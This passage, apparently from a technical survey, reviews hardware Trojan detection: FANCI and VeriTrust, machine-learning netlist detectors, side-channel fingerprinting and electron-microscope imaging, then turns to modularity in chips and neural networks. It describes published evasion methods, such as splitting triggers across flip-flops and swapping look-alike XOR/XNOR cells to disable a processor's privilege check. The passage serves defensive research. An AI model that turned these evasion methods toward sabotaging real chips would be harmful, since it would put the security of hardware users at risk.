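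Each input of a two-input XOR gate has a control value of 1, because flipping it always changes the output. For a two-input AND gate, the value is 1/2. If a trigger is a 40-input AND gate, flipping one input changes the output only when the other 39 are all 1. That is true in two of the 2<sup>40</sup> truth-table rows, one for each value of the flipped input, so the control value is 2/2<sup>40</sup> = 2<sup>−39</sup>, or about 2 in a trillion.

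FANCI cannot check all 2<sup>40</sup> rows, so it checks a fixed number of them and estimates the value. For the 40-input gate, the estimate will almost certainly be 0, which is close enough to the true value. The program then computes a single score, such as the average, from the control values of all the wires that feed v, and flags v if the score is below a threshold. It also measures how close a wire is to always being 0 or always being 1, which is similar to the skew that exposed Anti-SAT locks.

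Waksman and colleagues describe a Trojan that counts clock ticks and acts after 2<sup>40</sup> of them, or about 18 minutes at a billion ticks per second. A 40-bit counter feeds a comparator, whose output depends on each of the 40 wires as weakly as the AND gate's output does. FANCI flags the Trojan without the count having to finish.

The threshold is harder to choose for short triggers. Zhang, Yuan and Xu (2014), in *DeTrust*, work through a small case in which a Trojan with trigger inputs t and u alters an AND gate:

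y = (a AND b) OR (t AND u AND b)

| Input | Control value |
|---|---:|
| a | 0.375 |
| b | 0.625 |
| t | 0.125 |
| u | 0.125 |
| Average | 0.3125 |

FANCI flags y only if the threshold is above 0.3125. But each input of an ordinary three-input AND gate has a control value of 0.25, so at that threshold FANCI would also flag every such gate in the design.

Real Trojans usually have longer triggers, which allow a much lower threshold, but ordinary circuits also contain wide comparisons. Most processors check whether the result of a calculation is zero, and with 32-bit results, each bit has a control value of 2<sup>−31</sup> on the output of that check. *Trojan Localization using Symbolic Algebra* (Farahmandi, Huang and Mishra) reports that FANCI flags about 1% to 8% of the nodes in a circuit, and that it flags some even when there is no Trojan, so flags alone don't show that a circuit contains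 one. On a design with a million nodes, someone would have to examine 10,000 to 80,000 of them.

### The 2013 contest

Most tests of Trojan detectors use Trojans that the detectors' developers could study in advance. The 2013 Embedded Systems Challenge tested FANCI more fairly. Research groups from several continents hid Trojans in designs they chose, some of which the defenders had never seen, and tried to get them past FANCI. Waksman and colleagues had roughly three days to run FANCI on the submissions and examine the results by hand, which took about an hour per design. An attacking team earned one to five points for an undetected Trojan, with the most for one that would also escape high-quality testing.

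FANCI detected every Trojan that was rarely active. One was triggered by a 66-bit code and was easy to detect because FANCI analyses wires inside the circuit as well as the chip's inputs and outputs. Another used state machines to weaken the encryption in a DES cipher circuit, and took more manual work to locate.

FANCI missed most of the Trojans that acted often. One team submitted a Trojan that the reset signal switched on, and another team submitted one that was active during half of every clock cycle. FANCI is not meant to find these, since their triggers affect the circuit all the time. A third team combined a trigger that fired fairly often with a very large number of flip-flops, about one between each pair of complex gates. Waksman and colleagues say that anyone reading this netlist would immediately see that something was wrong, but that the Trojan's exact effect was hard to identify.

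Some designs were also so large that FANCI would have needed more than three days for certain modules, and the team ran incomplete analyses on those.

Waksman and colleagues conclude that FANCI and ordinary testing complement each other, because tests should expose Trojans that act often and FANCI should flag those that act rarely. The contest supports the claim about FANCI better than the claim about testing, since nobody measured whether testing would have caught the Trojans that FANCI missed. Every submission contained exactly one Trojan, so the contest could not show how often the defenders would have wrongly reported a Trojan in a clean design.

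### VeriTrust, and how DeTrust avoided both programs

*VeriTrust* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2013) takes a third approach and looks for inputs that the circuit doesn't need. It records which combinations of values occur during testing, treats any output as acceptable for the rest, and then checks whether this makes any input redundant.

Suppose that t and u in the altered AND gate above are never both 1 during testing. VeriTrust can then assign any output to the untested rows of the truth table. If it assigns a AND b, t and u no longer affect the output, so it flags both as possible trigger inputs. This result does not depend on how the gates are arranged, so VeriTrust also catches the two-multiplexer circuit that UCI missed. It raises false alarms when the tests have not exercised an ordinary input enough.

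FANCI and VeriTrust both detected every Trojan in Trust-Hub, a public collection of circuits with known Trojans. In 2014, three of VeriTrust's developers showed in *DeTrust* how an attacker could evade both. The attacker spreads the trigger over several small blocks of logic separated by flip-flops, and mixes it with logic the circuit needs anyway. FANCI's analysis stops at flip-flops, so it covers each block separately, and within a block each input affects the output often enough to have an unremarkable control value. VeriTrust finds no redundant input because every input does something useful during testing. The full trigger still fires extremely rarely, because it requires a specific sequence of events over many clock ticks.

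This exploits a gap between FANCI and ordinary testing, which complement each other only if FANCI flags every Trojan rare enough to escape testing. Waksman and colleagues had already noted that FANCI's analysis stopped at flip-flops and needed to continue past them. Zhang and colleagues discussed extending both FANCI and VeriTrust in this way, and found that it makes an attacker's work harder but takes a great deal of computation and is not a complete defence.

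UCI and its two successors each lasted about a year before someone published Trojans that avoided them. In each case, some of the attackers had worked on the method they defeated or a close relative of it, and they knew exactly what it measured. Logic locking had a similar history, except that the designers were hiding circuitry and the attackers were looking for it. Avoiding detection would be harder for an attacker who didn't know which program the defender would run. But these programs are public, and Zhang and colleagues point out that an attacker can run FANCI on a Trojan before delivering it, because running FANCI doesn't require knowing the defender's tests.

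### Detectors trained on Trust-Hub

Many later programs learn from examples what Trojans look like. Researchers describe each gate or wire with a list of numbers, label it as malicious or ordinary, and train a classifier to predict the label. Nearly all of these programs use examples from Trust-Hub.

An influential early detector, by Hasegawa and colleagues, used five numbers for each wire. One counted the gate inputs two levels back. The others gave the distance to the nearest flip-flop in each direction, to the nearest chip input and to the nearest chip output. The detector's recall, the share of malicious wires it flagged, was 82.6%. In *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection*, Whitten, Wolff and Papachristou (2026) used the published tables to calculate its precision, the share of flagged wires that were malicious, as 5.13%. About 19 of every 20 flags were therefore false.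 On average, the detector flagged about half of the ordinary wires.

Whitten and colleagues trained newer classifiers on the same five numbers and got much better results. XGBoost had a precision of 48.08% and a recall of 69.44%. A random forest, which trains hundreds of decision trees on different samples of the data and averages their answers, had a precision of 58.46% and a recall of 52.78%.

But Whitten and colleagues split the gates between training and testing at random, which can make a detector look better than it is. Trust-Hub often puts several different Trojans into the same host circuit. With a random split, a classifier trains on some gates of a host and is then tested on others, or on nearly identical gates from another version of the same host, so it may do well by memorizing the host.

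Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol effects on feature-based hardware-Trojan detection across Trust-Hub families*, measured how much this matters. They used 16 netlists based on five host circuits, with 49,124 gates in total, 340 of them malicious. They described each gate with 36 numbers covering its type, its connections and how often nearby wires changed in simulation. They kept the data, classifiers and settings the same and changed only which gates they held back for testing. The table gives averages over the five hosts. F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), and is 1 for a perfect detector.

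| Gates held back for testing | Random forest F1 | XGBoost F1 | Random forest recall | Random forest false-positive rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A random tenth of all gates | 0.914 | 0.946 | 85.4% | 0.06% |
| One whole netlist | 0.636 | 0.732 | 57.4% | 0.11% |
| All versions of one host | 0.460 | 0.464 | 39.1% | 0.31% |

Holding out a whole netlist is not enough, because another version of the same host may remain in the training data. Four of the five hosts had more than one version, and in those four, all but two of the 46,628 ordinary gates shared a name with a gate in another version. F1 fell by about half when the classifiers had not trained on any version of the host.

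The averages also combine very different results. Recall for the held-out host was at least 92% on one circuit and at most 20% on another. On the smallest, a serial interface, the random forest found only 7% of the malicious gates. Xiao and colleagues stress that five hosts are too few for a general estimate. Their evidence for the direction of the effect is stronger, because F1 fell for every host with both tree-based classifiers, and the drop remained when they changed the random seeds or removed circuits whose files had needed repair.

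Their results also bear on the idea behind UCI and FANCI, because rare activity was a poor guide to which gates were malicious in these circuits, at least as measured by simulation with random inputs. Using only the seven numbers that describe activity, such as how often a wire is 1 and how often it changes, the random forest had an F1 of 0.215 even with a random division of the gates, and 0.064 on an unfamiliar host. Using only the 13 numbers that describe connections, it had an F1 of 0.920 with the random division and 0.544 on an unfamiliar host.

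SALTY, a graph neural network cited by Whitten and colleagues, does better on unfamiliar hosts. Its developers tested it on whole families of circuits held back from training, and it found 98.47% of the malicious gates and correctly passed 98.14% of the ordinary ones. It describes each gate with 125 numbers, so a richer description may solve part of the problem. However, its developers did not report precision, which determines how much work the flags create.

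### False alarms on a large chip

Suppose a design has a million gates, 100 of them malicious. If the random forest performed as well on it as it did on unfamiliar hosts, it would flag 39.1% of the malicious gates, or about 39, and 0.31% of the 999,900 ordinary gates, or about 3,100. Only about one flag in 80 would be correct. The table repeats the calculation for two other detectors.

| Detector | Recall | False-positive rate | Malicious gates flagged | Ordinary gates flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
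|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Random forest | 39.1% | 0.31% | 39 | 3,100 | 1.2% |
| XGBoost | 54.9% | 0.74% | 55 | 7,400 | 0.7% |
| SALTY | 98.47% | 1.86% | 98 | 18,600 | 0.5% |

This is only an illustration. Xiao and colleagues make no claim about industrial designs, and nobody knows whether these rates would hold on one. But it shows how strongly the results depend on how rare Trojan gates are. In their data, one gate in 144 was malicious, compared with one in 10,000 here. The random forest's false-positive rate would have to be about 80 times lower for half of its flags to be correct in the larger design.

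A clean chip of this size would also produce about 3,100 flags, so an engineer couldn't tell from the number of flags whether there was a Trojan. At ten minutes each, checking all the flags would take more than 500 hours. It might take less time, because the gates of a Trojan connect to one another and an engineer could examine neighbouring flags together. That would help most if the false flags were scattered around the chip, but these error rates don't show whether they are.

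Some evidence suggests that detectors do worse on large designs. Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband (2025), in *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs*, point out that Trust-Hub circuits have at most tens of thousands of gates, while netlists for commercial chips have between a million and a hundred million. They wrote a program that adds Trojan-like circuits to large netlists, the largest of which had 1.78 million nodes, without changing the design's behaviour while the trigger is inactive. State-of-the-art graph-based detectors failed to find the added circuits. The test was demanding because the program chose places that were difficult to control and observe and that it predicted would be hard for detectors, as a real attacker would have good reason to do.

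### Known and unknown Trojans

Detection works much better when the defender knows which Trojans to look for. The design-software company Cadence organised a 2025 contest at the design-automation conference ICCAD in which teams had to find ten known types of Trojan in synthesised netlists. Eight types came from Trust-Hub and two from industrial arithmetic circuits. The teams had the RTL code for all ten types, along with 30 labelled netlists to practise on. The final test had 60 netlists, 40 with a Trojan and 20 without.

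*Demystifying Gate-Level Localization of RTL Trojans* (Nader Tehrani, Davoodi and Topaloglu, 2026) reports that the top five teams had an average F1 of 0.886 when identifying the malicious gates. Even with a fixed list of ten Trojans, the teams wrongly flagged 30% of the clean netlists as infected.

Nader Tehrani and colleagues' own program, LoRD, did better by using hand-written rules instead of learning from data. Each type of Trojan has its own rule, except for two similar types that share one. For a Trojan that leaks a key, LoRD looks for a long chain of flip-flops linked by OR gates, where XOR gates combine the last few outputs with other signals. For a Trojan that alters two bits of an address, it looks for a NOR gate that has a large fan-in cone and feeds exactly two OR gates.

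LoRD's average F1 was 0.957. The contest awarded up to 3 points for each netlist with a Trojan, and LoRD averaged 2.957. It also passed 19 of the 20 clean netlists and processed all 60 in under a minute. For comparison, the researchers trained a BERT-type language model on the practice netlists, and its average F1 was 0.254. It found most of the malicious gates but flagged far too many others.

These results show that synthesis does not hide a known Trojan very well. The rules still worked after the synthesis program had rearranged the gates, and for Trojans with different constants and word sizes. But Nader Tehrani and colleagues had the Trojans' source code when they wrote the rules. Some rules also depend on names in the contest's netlists that showed which wires belonged to the same word. An analyst who had recovered a netlist from silicon would first have to group the wires into words,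 a step that introduces errors.

A rule like this doesn't protect against a Trojan built in another way. Farahmandi and colleagues criticized an earlier program for this reason. It used hand-made templates to find Trust-Hub's Trojans, and they expected it to fail on new designs. Researchers have rarely tested even learned detectors on a completely new Trojan. When Xiao and colleagues excluded a host circuit from training, the remaining hosts could still contain similar Trojans, so the lower scores reflect the unfamiliar host more than an unfamiliar attack. They also didn't test the detector against an attacker who adapts to it.

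A good specification would help with unknown Trojans, because the defender could look for any behaviour it doesn't allow. Language-model agents have begun to audit netlists in this way, though they still miss defects that appear only on rare inputs. Sturton and colleagues consider a complete formal proof impractical for an entire processor but suggest one for the small parts that matter most to security, such as the circuit that decides when a program gets full control of the processor. Trying to prove that this circuit follows its specification would have exposed the Trojan they hid from UCI, whatever its gates looked like. It would not find a Trojan elsewhere in the chip that copied a secret key to an output.

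## Comparing a finished chip with a trusted reference: side channels and imaging

A designer who suspects the factory can look for any difference between the finished chip and a trusted reference, without knowing what the circuit does or what a Trojan would look like. The designer can compare the chip's power use or timing with that of a verified chip, or compare microscope images of the chip with the layout file. Neither comparison will reveal a Trojan that was already in the layout.

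### Fingerprinting chips by their power use

Gates draw current when they switch, so a recording of a chip's power use over time, called a trace, depends on its circuitry. In 2007 Agrawal and colleagues proposed using traces as fingerprints, in *Trojan Detection using IC Fingerprinting*. Their method works as follows:

1. Choose a few chips at random and record their traces while they process a fixed set of inputs.
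2. Take these chips apart and check them against the layout. If they are clean, their traces can serve as a reference even though the chips no longer exist.
3. Work out from the traces how much clean chips normally differ.
4. Record traces from all the other chips with the same inputs, and flag any that fall outside the normal range.

The researchers tested this on simulated RSA encryption circuits, with Trojans that took up between 0.01% and 1.4% of the main circuit's area. They imitated manufacturing differences by randomly varying the properties of the gates. Simply comparing power use was not enough to find the small Trojans, so they used a statistical method, the Karhunen–Loève expansion, to identify the main ways clean chips differ. For example, one chip may draw slightly more power than another throughout the trace. Setting these differences aside makes it easier to see a Trojan that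 draws extra power at particular moments.

"Trojan Detection Using IC Fingerprinting" reports detecting simulated Trojans three to four orders of magnitude smaller than the main circuit. The result is strong, but real chips can vary in ways that a simulation leaves out.

### Why more measurements stop helping

Each trace contains random measurement noise, which an analyst can reduce by averaging. Chips also differ because of process variation, meaning small differences in the size and doping of their transistors. These differences are a fixed property of each chip, so measuring the same chip again doesn't reduce them. If σ<sub>n</sub> is the noise in one trace and σ<sub>c</sub> is the spread between clean chips, the average of m traces varies from chip to chip with a standard deviation of

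√(σ<sub>c</sub><sup>2</sup> + σ<sub>n</sub><sup>2</sup>/m)

Suppose that clean chips draw 100 milliwatts (mW) on average, σ<sub>c</sub> is 2 mW, σ<sub>n</sub> is 5 mW, and a Trojan adds 0.1 mW.

| Traces averaged | Remaining noise (mW) | Total spread (mW) | Trojan's effect ÷ total spread |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 5 | 5.39 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 2.06 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 2.00 | 0.05 |

The first hundred traces help, but the next 9,900 make almost no difference. A threshold of three standard deviations above the average flags about 1.4 of every 1,000 clean chips and 1.6 of every 1,000 with the Trojan. A Trojan would have to draw 6 mW, or 6% of the chip's normal power, to be flagged half the time. Measuring more clean chips would give a better estimate of the 2 mW spread but would not reduce it. *Variability aware Golden Reference Free methodology for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2022)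 also says that process variation can hide a very small Trojan, even with golden chips available.

One remedy is self-referencing, which compares measurements from the same chip with each other. Suppose the example chip has two identical halves and all its transistors draw 2% more power than average. Each half then draws 51 mW instead of 50, but the difference between them is still zero. A Trojan in one half raises that half's power to 51.1 mW. If the halves of a clean chip typically differ by only 0.05 mW, the Trojan's effect is twice the normal spread between halves, whereas it was a twentieth of the spread between chips. Self-referencing can't remove variation within a chip, so that variation limits what it can detect.

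### Delay, electromagnetic fields and reflected signals

A Trojan can also slow a chip down, because its trigger has to connect to existing wires and each connection adds a little electrical load. An engineer can measure the delay of a path by raising the clock frequency until the path no longer produces its result in time. *LASCA* (2020) combines this kind of measurement with machine learning to avoid needing a golden chip. Small Trojans are hard to find with this method too. A2 delayed its wire by about 1.2 picoseconds, whereas a 1% manufacturing difference on a path that takes that processor's whole clock cycle is 40 picoseconds.

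A probe held over the chip can pick up electromagnetic emissions from a small area, which reduces the background from the rest of the circuit. But these emissions, like most power use, come from switching, and a dormant Trojan switches very little. An attacker can reduce its activity further. Jin and Sullivan's *Real-Time Trust Evaluation in Integrated Circuits* describes a Trojan that uses power gating, a standard way of cutting off power to idle circuitry, and shows that it could escape advanced side-channel fingerprinting while dormant.

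In *Creating a Backscattering Side Channel to Enable Detection of Dormant Hardware Trojans* (2019), Nguyen, Cheng and colleagues instead transmitted a signal at the chip and measured the reflection, or backscatter. As transistors switch, they change the chip's impedance (its opposition to alternating current), which changes the reflected signal. A Trojan's connections can affect the impedance even if its payload never acts. They trained their detector on one FPGA board and tested it on nine others. It identified the dormant Trojans in every measurement of an altered circuit and raised no false alarms on clean circuits.

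A follow-up, *A Novel Golden-Chip-Free Clustering Technique Using Backscattering Side Channel* (Nguyen, Yilmaz and colleagues, 2020), sorted 100 FPGA boards into groups by their reflections, without a golden chip. The groups matched the clean and altered boards exactly, even with a trigger as small as 0.19% of the original circuit. This is better evidence than a simulation because the boards had real manufacturing differences. But 0.19% of a million-gate chip is 1,900 gates, and A2 needs as little as one gate.

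### Side-channel results from 2026

*PATCH-FFT* (Senevirathne and Rezaei, 2026) looked for dormant Trojans in the frequencies present in a power trace. It used public recordings of an AES cipher on an FPGA, with eight Trojans that leak the key. A transformer, the type of neural network used in language models, classified each trace as coming from a clean or an altered circuit. Its average accuracy was 89.56% for dormant Trojans and 92.31% for active ones, compared with about 50% for guessing.

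Results for dormant Trojans ranged from 77.3% to 100%. The easiest to find contained counters and similar logic that kept running before the trigger fired, so they were only partly dormant. The hardest to find leaked the key through small changes in the current that flows even when transistors are off.

The recordings for each Trojan came from a single FPGA, and the researchers split the traces at random between training and testing, so the test didn't include the chip-to-chip differences that limit fingerprinting. To imitate these differences, the researchers rescaled the test traces and added noise, which lowered accuracy on dormant Trojans to 80.42% at the highest setting. But the program normalises every trace before classifying it, so the rescaling had little effect and the noise caused nearly all the loss. Nobody has yet tested the method on unfamiliar boards or on fixed chips.

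Other recent work tries to detect Trojans without a reference. Tahghigh and Salmani (2026), in *Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans*, recorded electromagnetic traces from one FPGA as it encrypted many inputs, then used a program to sort the traces into clusters. The largest cluster is treated as normal, and a second, clearly separate cluster suggests that a Trojan was active part of the time. When a Trojan switched on about halfway through 1,000 encryptions, the traces formed two distinct clusters.

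This approach requires the Trojan to act during the measurement, and a Trojan with a 64-bit trigger would almost never do so by chance. The decision threshold is also too high to catch rare activity. A chip is treated as not suspicious if the estimated share of abnormal traces is below 20%, but Tahghigh and Salmani expect triggered Trojans to appear in only 2% to 5% of traces.

The same researchers also studied always-on Trojans. They analysed the emissions over time windows of different lengths and counted how many statistical components they needed to describe each result. They expected this number to vary on a clean chip and to stay more constant on one with a Trojan. In *Reference-Free Spectral Analysis of EM Side-Channels for Always-on Hardware Trojan Detection*, from January 2026, a key-leaking Trojan reduced the number to about three at several window lengths. In *Cross-Scale Persistence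 Analysis of EM Side-Channels for Reference-Free Detection*, from March, a Trojan based on the same Trust-Hub design kept it near the maximum of ten. Both results fit the prediction, although the number was low in one and high in the other. In both studies, the researchers also had a clean version of the circuit for comparison, which a buyer wouldn't have.

### Searching four chips for 40 changes

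Imaging avoids the problem of power variation because it shows the circuitry itself. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Kison and colleagues tested imaging on four real chips, made with 90, 65, 40 and 28 nm technology, for which they had the layout files. They could not add Trojans to finished chips, so one team changed the layout files instead (Ruhr University Bochum, *Detecting manipulations in microchips*). A second team then looked for the differences without knowing where they were.

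Chip layouts consist mostly of standard cells, which are ready-made gates and flip-flops from a library, and filler cells, which fill the gaps. The dataset *Back-Side SEM Images and Respective Modified GDSII Chip Designs* describes ten changes to each of four chips. On each chip, four changes replaced filler cells to imitate added logic, and six replaced a standard cell with another of the same size. The 40 changes affected about 0.001% of the cells.

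The second team ground away the back of each chip with a computer-controlled mill and removed the remaining silicon with a chemical etch. This exposed the lowest layer, where the cells are. The team photographed it with a scanning electron microscope and used software to stitch the images together and align them with the layout. Where the layout had a filler cell, the software checked for vias, the small vertical connections found in working cells. It compared each of the remaining cells with a picture of a cell that had the same label. These checks didn't require knowing what any of the cells did or how they worked together.

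Puschner and colleagues found 37 of the 40 changes.

| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cells, including filler | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area examined (mm<sup>2</sup>) | 2.089 | 1.848 | 1.052 | 0.962 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
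| Microscope time (hours) | 34 | 23 | 53 | 36 |
| Computing time (hours) | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

All three misses were replaced cells on the 28 nm chip. The software raised 517 false alarms, so only about one flag in 15 was correct. False alarms are much less of a problem here than they would be for the netlist detectors in the previous section, because a person can check a flag by comparing two pictures. Debris or dust caused 161 of the false alarms. On the 28 nm chip, a single speck or hair could cover a whole row of cells. Researchers at Ruhr University Bochum suggest using a clean room and a microscope designed for chips.

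Microscope time would be a greater obstacle on a large chip. At the rate for the 28 nm chip, imaging a 100 mm<sup>2</sup> chip, about the size of a phone's main processor, would take more than five months on one microscope. The images also show only the lowest layer, so they would not reveal a Trojan that reconnected existing cells through the wiring above.

### Cells that look the same

Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, used the same images to find out whether better pictures would have prevented the misses. They combined 50 examples of each cell type to map its vias accurately, then flagged any cell whose vias matched another type better than the type in the layout. This method found all 24 replaced cells, including the three the original study missed. It reduced false alarms for replaced cells from 343 to 91 on the 28 nm chip, but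 raised them from 6 to more than 5,000 on the 65 nm chip, where it often mistook bright spots for vias.

The original changes were fairly easy to see because the first team had chosen the replacement cells without looking for close matches. Dorschel and colleagues compared all pairs of cells with the same width but different functions. In the 28 nm library, five pairs had identical via patterns. The 90 nm and 40 nm libraries each had one such pair, and the 65 nm library had several that were nearly identical. In most of the closest pairs, one cell computes the inverse of the other, such as XOR and XNOR, or an inverter and a buffer (which passes its input on unchanged).

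An attacker could exploit these pairs. The researchers altered the layout of Ibex, a small processor, so that its privilege check always succeeded and any program could reach protected memory. This took three swaps between XOR and XNOR cells in the 65 nm version and two between inverters and buffers in the 28 nm version, with no changes to the wiring. They did not manufacture the altered processors, but the dataset's images show what nearly all the cells would have looked like. A test that tried to use protected memory without permission would expose this Trojan, and hiding it behind a rare trigger would take many more swaps.

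Sharper images of the same layer would not distinguish two cells with identical vias, but a designer can avoid using such cells. Dorschel and colleagues excluded the nine cell types in the five identical pairs from a 28 nm design, which increased its area by only 0.013% and its power use by only 0.022%. A factory could still insert one of the excluded cells, but it would look different from every cell in the design.

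### Imaging dopants and using X-rays

Ordinary images would not reveal the dopant Trojan described earlier, but in *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (2014), Sugawara and colleagues showed that an electron microscope can make altered doping visible. They removed a test chip's layers down to the contacts, which connect the transistors to the wiring. The electron beam charges regions differently depending on their doping, so some appear lighter and others darker. The researchers could distinguish all four combinations of doping that they needed to.

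The contacts are small, and Dorschel and colleagues estimated that this layer can require up to 16 times as many images as a metal layer. They also expect that getting such images with even quality across a whole chip will be expensive and difficult. Dopant changes are detectable, but no one has demonstrated a search for them on the scale of the Puschner study.

X-rays could in principle show a chip's structure without destroying the chip. Dorschel and colleagues note that high-resolution X-ray imaging of chips has so far required a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces very intense X-rays. Infrared light also passes through silicon and needs only ordinary equipment, but it shows less detail. In 2024 Aidukas and colleagues reported in *Nature* an X-ray resolution of about 4 nm, fine enough for the features of a modern chip. But their sample was cut from a chip and was only a few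 micrometres wide. Covering one square millimetre with samples five micrometres wide would take 40,000 of them, and cutting them out would destroy the chip.

### Choosing between measurement and imaging

| | Side-channel measurement | Electron-microscope imaging |
|---|---|---|
| Small Trojans | Difficult once the effect is smaller than the variation between chips | Can find one changed cell among more than a million |
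| Dormant Trojans | Harder to find than active ones | No harder to find than active ones |
| Cost | A probe or oscilloscope and a short measurement per chip | Specialist preparation and one to two days of microscope time per 1–2 mm<sup>2</sup> |
| Effect on the chip | None | Destroys it |
| Chips covered | All of them | A sample |
| Changes that add no gates | Found only if they measurably affect power, timing or emissions | Finds most swapped cells, but not identical-looking ones; altered doping needs a different procedure |

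Sampling is a serious weakness of imaging if an attacker has altered only a few chips. If a fraction f of the chips contain a Trojan, the chance that at least one of k randomly chosen chips has it is

1 − (1 − f)<sup>k</sup>

If one chip in 100 is altered, a defender who examines ten has less than a 10% chance of picking an altered one. A 95% chance requires examining 299 chips, which would take about 15 months on one microscope at 36 hours per chip.

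A defender can combine the two methods. *Trusted Electronic Systems with Untrusted COTS* proposes clustering chips by their power use, then testing and reverse engineering one chip from each cluster. In its experiments on FPGAs, the clustering was over 98% accurate. If the factory has altered every chip, they may all fall into one cluster, but taking any of them apart could reveal the Trojan. If it has altered only a few, those may form their own cluster, and the defender will examine one of them. This is least likely to work when only a few chips have a Trojan and its effect on power use is smaller than the normal variation between chips, since those chips will be clustered with the clean ones.

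## Modularity in designed chips, evolved circuits and trained networks

Engineers divide a chip into modules. Synthesis removes the boundaries between them from the netlist, but traces often remain in the gates. A trained neural network has no such designed division, and ordinary training has no step that rewards modularity.

A trained network may develop modules even though nobody designed them, so methods for finding a chip's modules may also work on networks. Evidence on this comes from a designed processor, an evolved electronic circuit, and trained networks themselves.

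### Two ways to define a module

By the usual definition, a system is modular if it divides into parts with many connections inside each part and few, well-defined ones between parts. One measure of this is the normalised cut, or n-cut, which some netlist tools also use. It adds up, over all the parts, the share of each part's connections that leave it:

n-cut = Σ W(X<sub>i</sub>, rest) / vol(X<sub>i</sub>)

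W is the total strength of the connections from part X<sub>i</sub> to the rest of the system. The part's volume, vol, is the total strength of its members' connections, with internal connections counted twice because both ends are members. A low n-cut means the division is modular.

Suppose six gates form two groups of three, with a wire between every pair in a group and one more wire joining the groups. Each group has a volume of 7 (three internal wires counted twice, plus the joining wire), so the n-cut is 1/7 + 1/7, about 0.29. If an analyst swaps the two gates connected by the joining wire, five wires cross between the groups and the n-cut rises to 10/7, about 1.43.

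Under a functional definition, a set of parts is a module if it does one job, regardless of how the parts are wired. The bits of a register are a module in this sense even if no wire runs between them. The two definitions often identify the same modules on a chip but can differ, and studies of neural networks have used both.

### A processor studied with the methods of neuroscience

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied common neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I, to test whether the methods would find modules that are known to exist. The Visual6502 group had already photographed the chip, recovered a netlist with 3,510 transistors and written a simulator that could run old video games. Jonas and Kording could therefore observe every wire at every moment and change any transistor, which no neuroscientist can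 do with a large brain.

They also knew that a good answer would describe how the processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and carries it out using registers and an arithmetic logic unit. It would also explain that this unit contains adders, which are made of gates, which are made of transistors.

The three "behaviours" in the study were the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. The simulation was too slow for anyone to play them, so the researchers recorded ten seconds of each game starting up. In one experiment, they forced each transistor permanently on, one at a time, and checked whether the system still drew the game's first frame.

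| Games that failed to start | Transistors |
|---|---:|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

The published figures add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors. Some of the 186 would be "Donkey Kong transistors" by the logic of many brain studies. Jonas and Kording call this conclusion grossly misleading, because the transistors belong to simple circuits, such as adders, that any program can use. Testing a different set of games would probably have singled out different transistors.

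Other methods also found patterns that explained little:

- Grouping transistors by their connections produced several "types", including one whose members store data, although the chip has only one physical type of transistor.
- The activity of a few transistors closely followed the brightness of the last pixel drawn. None of the five that the researchers display had any direct role in setting it.
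- Average activity in different regions showed rhythms like those in brain recordings, but they were by-products of the computation.
- A test of which regions' activity predicts activity elsewhere correctly linked the registers to the accumulator, which holds results. For Pitfall it missed the influence in the other direction.
- A program that reduced all the activity to six components found the clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory.

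The analyses did not reproduce the textbook account of the chip or reveal its modules, even though the data was complete and the modules existed at several levels. Failing to find modules in a neural network is therefore weak evidence that it has none.

The experiment is weaker evidence about reverse engineering in general, because most of the methods it tested summarise activity, whereas the netlist tools in earlier sections compute what a block of gates does and compare it with a library. Jonas and Kording acknowledge that they could have searched for adders if they had known the processor contained them. They also suggest making the processor repeat a single operation, which would have made the removal experiment more informative.

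### Replies to the processor study

Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* reports a divided reaction to the study. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist, said it expressed what most thoughtful people in the field already believed. Terrence Sejnowski called the comparison "provocative, but misleading". He argued that brains have redundant circuits that can take over from damaged ones, and that their connections change with learning. Software is also separate from hardware in a processor, but not in a brain.

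The last point matters for the removal experiment because the rules of Donkey Kong were in the game's program, which the researchers did not damage. They were looking for the game where it wasn't stored. A neural network has no separate program. Whatever it has learned is in its weights, and removing some of them can remove something specific it has learned.

Michael Lewicki made a different objection in Communications of the ACM. He argued that one group's failure does not mean a whole field would fail after decades of developing specialised tools. Benster, in *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, proposes such a tool. If researchers could set the state of a small circuit and observe its output, they could work out its function, then move up to larger circuits and eventually describe the whole hierarchy. Chip analysts do much the same when they simulate a block, but they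 need to know the block's boundaries first. Benster adds that nobody knows whether the brain has such a hierarchy.

The essay *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?* suggests that a trained network may be easier to understand from its activity than a designed chip. Engineers design each level of a computer so that the levels above it don't depend on its details. The same adder serves every program, so its activity is only loosely related to what appears on the screen. Training imposes no such levels. It adjusts every weight according to its effect on the final output, which may tie a network's internal activity more closely to things in the input. This would explain why simple methods, such as looking for the inputs that make a neuron most active, have found more in neural networks than they did in the 6502. The essay offers this as an untested guess, but it is useful because modularity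 that helps someone who knows the levels can hinder someone who only watches the system run.

### A circuit that nobody designed

*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes a circuit produced by trial and error. The circuit had to tell apart two audio tones, at 1 and 10 kilohertz, by outputting a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. It could use only 100 cells in one corner of an FPGA, without a clock or any outside component that could measure time. Each cell responds within about 5 nanoseconds, while even the higher tone takes 100,000 nanoseconds to repeat.

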